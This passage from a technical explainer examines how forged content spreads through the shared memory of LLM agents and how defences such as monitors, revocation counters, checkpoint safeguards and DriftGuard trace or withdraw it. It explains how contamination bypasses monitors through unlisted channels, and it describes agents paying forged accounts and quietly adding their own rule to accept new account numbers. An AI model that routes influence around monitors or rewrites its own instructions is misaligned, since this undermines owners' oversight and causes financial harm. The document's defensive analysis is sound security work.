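Guarding the agents' memory more carefully would not have stopped this influence from spreading in these cases, because nobody had listed the package service or the wiki as a memory store. Any place that one agent can write to and another can read can become shared memory. For the company, that includes the supplier spreadsheet, the calendar and the comments on a shared document. Limiting where an agent may write is therefore as important as labelling what it reads.

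### When contamination grows

Whether contamination dies out or grows depends on how many new carriers each carrier produces. Suppose that, in a larger company, each affected agent has 5 contacts, each contact adopts the idea with probability 0.4, and an agent that has adopted it passes it on with probability 0.8. These figures are only illustrative. The average number of new carriers is

5 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 1.6.

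The idea tends to spread if this number is above 1, at least until most agents have met it, and tends to die out if the number is below 1. Papadopoulos and colleagues state the same rule in terms of contacts. If a meeting transmits the idea with probability p, the idea tends to spread when agents meet more than 1/p others. Here p is 0.32, so the limit is just over three contacts.

Now suppose a monitor on the shared memory halves what gets through. If all five contacts go through memory, the number falls to 0.8 and the idea fades. If two of the five use direct messages or a wiki that bypass the monitor, it falls only to

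(3 × 0.32 × 0.5) + (2 × 0.32) = 1.12.

The monitor works equally well in both cases, but the idea still spreads in the second, where two contacts bypass it. By the tenth round, one initial carrier would lead to about three new carriers per round on average, compared with 0.1 if everything went through memory. With two contacts bypassing it, the monitor would have to block more than 62.5% of what it checks to bring the average number of new carriers per existing carrier below 1. If four contacts bypassed it, even a perfect monitor would fail, because those four alone would bring that average to 1.28.

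The calculation above assumes a fixed adoption rate, which is a simplification. In *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026) asked models whether they would accept a forecast of tomorrow's temperature, given how many of ten peers already had. Adoption followed an S-shaped curve, staying low when few peers had accepted the forecast and then rising steeply. For a plausible forecast, it took three expert peers to reach a 50% chance of adoption, but more than nine unreliable ones. A fixed rate therefore probably overstates the danger from a single contaminated agent and understates it once several agree.

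In their simulations of 30 agents, beliefs also spread further in close-knit groups than in random networks with the same number of links, reaching an average of 67% of agents instead of 43%. Once every agent had accepted a belief, it remained after the researchers removed the agents that had promoted it. If real teams behave this way, a monitor installed after a false belief has spread may not remove it. However, the models were small (3 and 7 billion parameters) and answered with a single word, so the figures may not apply to agents that can look things up.

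### Noninterference up to what the owner sees

*PerMIT*, the system whose gate prompts someone to confirm untrusted text before use, includes a second theorem called Reasoning Integrity, a limited form of noninterference.

Take two runs, ρ₁ and ρ₂. They start with the same trusted memory, history and logs. The user types the same things, and the runs use the same random choices and the same schedule for the same length of time. The untrusted content may be completely different. Then

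DT(ρ₁) = DT(ρ₂) ⟹ Beh(ρ₁) = Beh(ρ₂).

Beh is the planning model's behavior, which consists of all its memory operations, its tool calls and the replies it receives. DT, the display transcript, is a complete record of what the system showed the user, including previews and confirmation requests, and of what the user decided. Full noninterference would require the right-hand side to hold unconditionally.

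Suppose an attacker plants fifty forged invoices in the store. The Payer behaves exactly as it would have without them, provided the owner sees the same screens and makes the same decisions. The theorem holds whatever the invoices contain, so it covers copied instructions, persuasive arguments and hidden traits. This is because the planning model never reads unconfirmed text and receives the same reply whatever that text contains. The proof makes the same assumptions about labels, stored items and the display as PerMIT's theorem about sensitive tools, and the researchers again checked the single-user version in Lean.

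Once the two transcripts differ, even because of one honest invoice with a new amount, the theorem does not limit how far the agent's behaviour may differ afterwards. It therefore does not limit the influence of a misleading summary once the owner has accepted it. An auditor can find in the transcript when the owner accepted the summary, but the theorem does not help the owner decide whether to accept it.

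Influence can also pass through the owner. Suppose an owner reads a false claim in a preview and rejects it, but half remembers it and types a different request the next day. The claim has then crossed the boundary through the owner's own memory, which labels on the shared memory cannot track. The theorem does not cover this case, because it compares runs in which the user types the same words.

A trait in the model's weights is outside the theorem for a different reason. Both runs use the same model, so a planning model that favours one supplier because of its training does so in both. Because its behaviour is identical, the theorem is satisfied despite the bias.

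An agent that opened a wiki through PerMIT would receive a handle instead of the posts, and could not adopt a plan from them unless the user accepted the text. This protection works only if every path to the outside goes through PerMIT's interface. The agents in the July incident communicated through a service that their designers had provided for another purpose.

Suppose the company installs PerMIT after June's mistaken payment. The bank statement arrives as untrusted text, and when the Payer next tries to use account X, the gate shows the owner the account number and its source, the bank statement. A busy owner might well accept that. The screen would be more useful if it also showed that the account first reached the company in an invoice. Showing this requires the payment reference, which links the statement back to the Payer's own action.

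## Tracing and withdrawing a memory that others have used

In July, the real supplier phones to ask why it has not received June's payment, and the owner realises that the invoice naming account X was a forgery. By then the agents have built on it. Drawn as a graph, with a link from each item to whatever came out of it, the damage runs as follows:

- The forged invoice, together with nine honest ones, leads to the Bookkeeper's summary.
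- The summary, together with the owner's payment policy, leads to the Planner's note on whom to pay and where.
- The Planner's note leads to June's payment to account X.
- The payment leads to a line on the bank statement, and that line leads to the Bookkeeper's later note that the company pays this supplier at account X.

Deleting the invoice leaves everything after it in place.

The classical models are little help here because they mostly concern prevention. Biba's theorem limits where low-integrity data can flow, but it has no rule for an item that turns out to be bad after others have read it. Clark and Wilson's log lets an auditor reconstruct what each procedure did, and a verification procedure can show that the data is no longer valid. A person then has to work out the correction, which is manageable for a few ledger entries but much harder in a store where agents write all day and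 draw on each other's notes.

Truth-maintenance systems, which early AI researchers introduced in 1979, recorded the reasons for each belief and withdrew the belief when its reasons failed. *Keep Your Receipts* (Choudhary, 2026) points out that such methods assume the recorded reasons really produced the belief. However, a language model's account of its own reasons is often wrong.

### Revocation counters

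ClawMMU, the design that labels agents' memory with levels of authority, also gives every item a revocation counter. The counter starts at 0 and rises by one whenever the owner revokes or corrects the item. When an agent derives a new item x, the software lists every source s that x came from, directly or indirectly, and copies each source's current counter c(s) into x's label as cₓ(s). The label stays valid only if

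cₓ(s) = c(s) for every source s of x.

The invoice's counter was 0 when the Bookkeeper wrote its summary, so the summary's label contains a 0 for the invoice. The label on the Planner's note also contains this 0, because it lists indirect sources too. When the owner revokes the invoice, its counter goes to 1, and both labels become invalid at once. Notes that draw only on the payment policy are unaffected.

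The software compares the counters when an agent retrieves an item or tries to act on it, rather than searching for invalid items and deleting them. Hu and colleagues chose this because copies may sit in caches, search indexes and checkpoints, where software can't easily find them all. A checkpoint is a saved copy of an agent's state that software can restore after a crash. If someone restores a checkpoint from June, the old summary returns with its counter value of 0. ClawMMU keeps the current counters outside checkpoints, so the invoice's counter is still 1 and the summary stays invalid.

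The counters can also invalidate too much. A correction has the same effect as a revocation, so fixing a typing error in the payment policy would invalidate every note based on it. The counters follow only recorded links, so they invalidate the Bookkeeper's later note about account X only if a payment reference links the bank statement to the invoice.

June's payment does not come back. Hu and colleagues list actions taken before a revocation as an open problem.

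### Marking an item is not enough

When the old summary's label is invalid, ClawMMU treats the summary as newly arrived content, which an agent may still read as untrusted evidence. The monitor would refuse a payment to an account number that traces to the revoked invoice, but the summary could still influence the agent's other decisions.

Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, measured how strong such influence can be. They gave five memory systems an outdated policy that allowed something harmful and a newer one that forbade it. None enforced revocation in every case. Two returned the outdated policy although they had marked it as revoked, one only because the researchers had switched off its filter. Both ranked the outdated policy above the newer one every time. Agents then took the harmful action in 43.1% of 1,620 trials. Telling them to disregard outdated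 facts reduced this only to 37.2%, because the retrieved text did not show which policy was outdated. Withholding items marked as revoked reduced it to zero.

An origin label would not have helped, because the organisation itself had written the outdated policy. A store has to check whether an item is still valid as well as where it came from, but an outdated item may not be marked as outdated. When the five systems had to work out from ordinary text that one policy replaced another, one marked the old policy in six of nine scenarios, another in four, and the other three in none.

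As soon as someone retracts an item, MemTX, the transaction system by Li and colleagues described earlier, follows the links to everything derived from it. The system revokes beliefs and quarantines summaries so that an agent can rebuild them from the remaining sources. If an action is reversible, MemTX records that somebody must reverse it; otherwise, it logs the action as "leaked". For the company, June's payment would appear in that log, so the owner would at least know to call the bank.

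Removing this repair step lowered MemTX's task success by about 11 percentage points. Rebuilding was less reliable than withdrawing. In a scripted test, MemTX withdrew everything it should have in the two longest chains it failed, but no agent rebuilt the final belief in time.

A memory may need to be withdrawn even without an attack. *PACMI* (2026) gives the example of a hotel that sells out after an agent has recommended it. The paper describes a graph that links evidence to the memories and decisions that depend on it, so that news of the sellout can also affect the earlier recommendation.

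### Asking the agent to clean up

The owner might ask an agent to remove anything wrong from its memory. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 310 cases in each of 24 combinations of agent software, memory system and model. In one example, a supplier's document gives payment instructions that expire on 30 June. The agent stores them without the expiry date and uses them for an invoice in July.

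The bad content persisted in memory in 84.2% of cases. The researchers then gave the agent a general clean-up request that did not identify the bad item. On average, agents removed or neutralised the bad content in 86.3% of the poisoned cases, but kept all the good memories they should have in only 62.5%. They did both in 56.1%. Counting only how often agents removed or neutralised bad content would therefore make the repairs look much better than they were.

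Repair success depended heavily on the software around the model. With GPT-5.5 and a memory system called A-MEM, repair succeeded in 93% of cases under one agent program and 24% under another. Each case ran only once, and a language model judged most of the outcomes. Its judgments matched those of human reviewers about 91% of the time. Small differences between combinations therefore mean little, but this one is too large to dismiss.

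### Restoring an earlier state

The owner could instead restore the whole store to its state before the invoice arrived. This would discard all the honest work done since and could cause a second payment.

*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that sends Bob $500 and then crashes because a service Bob controls returns a malformed reply. The software restores a checkpoint from before the transfer. The agent then has no record of paying, so it pays again. Banks normally detect a repeated request by its reference number, but the model generates a new number the second time, and Bob receives $1,000 in total. In the paper's experiment, all ten restores led to a duplicate payment, while ten runs without a restore led to none.

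Restoring a checkpoint can also bring back a spent approval, because the agent regains any single-use token the checkpoint contains. Two attempts to reuse such a token succeeded when the service checked only the token's signature. A service that kept its own list of spent tokens rejected every attempt.

ACRFence would log each irreversible action outside the agent. After a restore, a model would compare any new call with the log. If the call meant the same as an earlier one, the agent would receive the recorded reply and the action would not run again. If it differed, the software would block it until someone explicitly started a new branch of work. Zheng and colleagues have tested the attacks but not built this defence, and they acknowledge that the model could err or an attacker could fool it.

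The three designs cover different parts of the problem:

| | ClawMMU | MemTX | ACRFence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items derived from a bad source | Become invalid at their next use | Revoked or quarantined at once | Not covered |
| An old checkpoint returns | Invalid items stay invalid | Partly covered, according to Hu and colleagues | Earlier actions do not run again |
| A payment already made | Not covered | Logged for a person to deal with | Not reversed |

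The company could prevent most duplicates more simply by having ordinary software build each payment reference from the supplier and invoice number. A retry would then carry the same reference, so the bank could recognise the duplicate. Later work takes a more general approach. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) gives a machine-checked specification of how agents should resume from checkpoints and measures five frameworks against it. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) argues that earlier studies, including *ACRFence*, do not fully analyse the security of restoring agents.

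### Finding the item to withdraw

In the cases so far, the owner knew which item was bad. Often, though, the only evidence is an agent's bad behaviour, and the owner naturally suspects the model rather than the memory.

Ahad and colleagues applied three existing methods for explaining failures in agent teams to 64 failures from their study of uploaded documents that led agents to disclose identifiers. They knew that a memory item had caused every failure. One method attributed all 64 to the model, another attributed 32 to the model and 32 to memory, and the third classified all 64 as ambiguous. A company that relied on the first method would retrain its model but leave the document in the store, so the failure would recur.

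They attribute this to the logs, which show a bad output, no alarms and a document that reads like ordinary policy. A faulty model with a clean memory could produce the same records. But the test included no failures caused by the model, so it cannot show whether the first method uses evidence poorly or attributes every failure to the model.

Their alternative is counterfactual testing. The software removes one memory item at a time, starting with those the agents retrieve most often, then reruns the agents several times and checks whether the harm stops. This identified the cause in 21 of 24 usable cases (87.5%). It raised no false alarms in 14 harmless cases, but with so few, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 22%. In the other three usable cases, the harm continued after the bad item was removed because earlier outputs still led the model to include patient identifiers,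 as in their tests of permanent labels.

Testing one item at a time also fails when two items have the same effect. If the Payer retrieves both the Bookkeeper's summary and its later note, removing only one changes nothing because the other still gives account X. Testing every combination is rarely practical, since 20 items have more than a million combinations. A derivation graph would help because it shows that both items descend from the same invoice, so the software can remove them together.

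Reruns are also too slow to protect a working agent. Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DriftGuard*, run them in advance and train a smaller model to predict the results:

1. Just before an agent acts, the software saves its state and continues the task twice. In one run, a model has rewritten a single retrieved memory to remove any suspected harmful instruction.
2. The software records whether the rewrite changed the next action, stopped an attack, prevented a policy violation or rescued a failed task. It repeats the comparison three times and takes the majority result.
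3. The smaller model learns to predict these four effects from what is available before the agent acts.
4. In use, it scores each retrieved memory by the highest of the four predictions. Another model rewrites any memory above a threshold before the agent sees it.

In tests with three kinds of attack on three benchmarks, DriftGuard cut attack success rates from 20–77% to 3–6%. The largest drop, from 77.4% to 3.3%, was for attacks using memories that have no effect until a particular subject comes up. DriftGuard added 1.52 seconds per task, while direct reruns took about 20 times as long.

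DriftGuard is less precise as a guide to what to withdraw. On MPBench, with agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna, about 4% of retrieved memories were harmful. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of the harmless memories, DriftGuard found 55% of the harmful ones, so roughly four in five flagged memories were harmless. The owner could use the score to decide what to investigate first, but should not use it to decide what to delete. Pan and colleagues also tested only one memory at a time, so their method has the same difficulty with items that act together, and they do not guarantee safety against new attacks.

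### How much one withdrawal should take with it

Every method that follows links depends on which links the software records. If the software records everything in an agent's context as a source for what the agent writes, it includes memories that influenced the agent without being acknowledged, but withdrawing one memory can then invalidate much of the store.

The earlier formula for label creep shows how quickly this happens. Suppose 1 item in 1,000 is a forged invoice and agents rewrite a fifth of the store in each round. After six rounds, about half the store descends from a forged invoice if every new item has 20 recorded sources, but only about 0.3% does if every new item has two. Real retrieval is not random, so forged invoices would mostly affect notes about payments, but the difference would probably still be large.

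Recording only the sources that an agent cites keeps withdrawals small, but those withdrawals would miss any influence the agent did not declare, including the kind of copying that MemTX's commit checks did not catch.

Choudhary tried an intermediate approach on a knowledge graph, a store of linked facts, which a model had built from 300 medical abstracts, 61 of them from papers that journals had retracted. For every item x, the model had to supply a "receipt" listing sets of evidence S₁, ..., Sₘ, each supposedly sufficient on its own to support x. After evidence D is withdrawn, x remains if at least one Sᵢ contains nothing from D. For example, the supplier's address could remain after the invoice is withdrawn if a signed contract also gives it.

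Before any clean-up, 32.2% of searches returned content that no longer had adequate support. Recall below is the share of results that searches still returned, out of those they would have returned after a perfect clean-up.

| What the clean-up removes | Searches with invalid content | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Facts taken directly from retracted papers | 28.0% | 89.3% |
| Everything the receipts no longer support | 0.8% | 99.9% |
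| The same, plus every summary that used a retracted paper | 0.4% | 99.9% |
| Everything that used a retracted paper | 0.0% | Up to 1.6 points lower |

Removing only the direct facts, which is common practice, did very little. Removing everything caused surprisingly little loss, but the links in this graph were fairly narrow. The loss would probably be much greater in a store that counted an agent's whole context.

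Receipts for summaries were unreliable. To check them, Choudhary removed the withdrawn evidence and asked the model five times whether it would still reach the same conclusion. In the two main tests, which covered only 28 clear cases, about two thirds of the summary receipts were wrong, almost always because a summary was kept when it should have been removed. Over ten further deletions, 41% were wrong. When the model gave a separate receipt for each sentence, 88% to 100% were right, but its sentences averaged 7 words instead of 16, which made the summary choppier. The check itself can also be wrong, because a model may repeat a conclusion from its training even when no remaining source supports it.

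Rebuilding the graph without the retracted papers would avoid the need for receipts, but the model builds a different graph each time. Two builds from identical documents differed in 29,475 items, while leaving out the retracted papers changed 6,248. A rebuild would remove the retracted papers, but comparing the old and new graphs wouldn't show which earlier conclusions had depended on them.

The company could record both kinds of link. When the owner revokes the invoice, software would withdraw every sentence whose receipt depends on it. Notes written while the invoice was only in the agent's context would stay readable, but no agent could base a payment on them until a fresh session had rebuilt them from the remaining sources. This would still inconvenience the owner, but mainly where a mistake could cost money.

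### What withdrawal cannot reach

Some copies have no links at all. *Always-On Agents* (2026) says that supposedly deleted information may remain in raw logs, cached prompts, saved procedures and the numerical indexes used for search. It adds that summarising too loosely destroys the record that a later withdrawal would need to follow.

An agent's habits are even harder to trace and withdraw. Suppose that, while the forged invoice was in its context, the Bookkeeper wrote in its own instructions file that it should always accept a supplier's newest account number. This rule mentions neither the invoice nor account X, so a search for the invoice's wording would not find it, as with the adopted goals described earlier. If the software does not track that file, revoking the invoice leaves the rule in force, and the Bookkeeper will apply it to the next forged invoice.

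After a serious incident, the owner should therefore replace the agents' instructions and saved procedures with approved copies, even if nothing links them to the invoice. The agents would also lose some useful habits. The company would still have no control over emails already sent to the accountant or any model trained on the store in the meantime.
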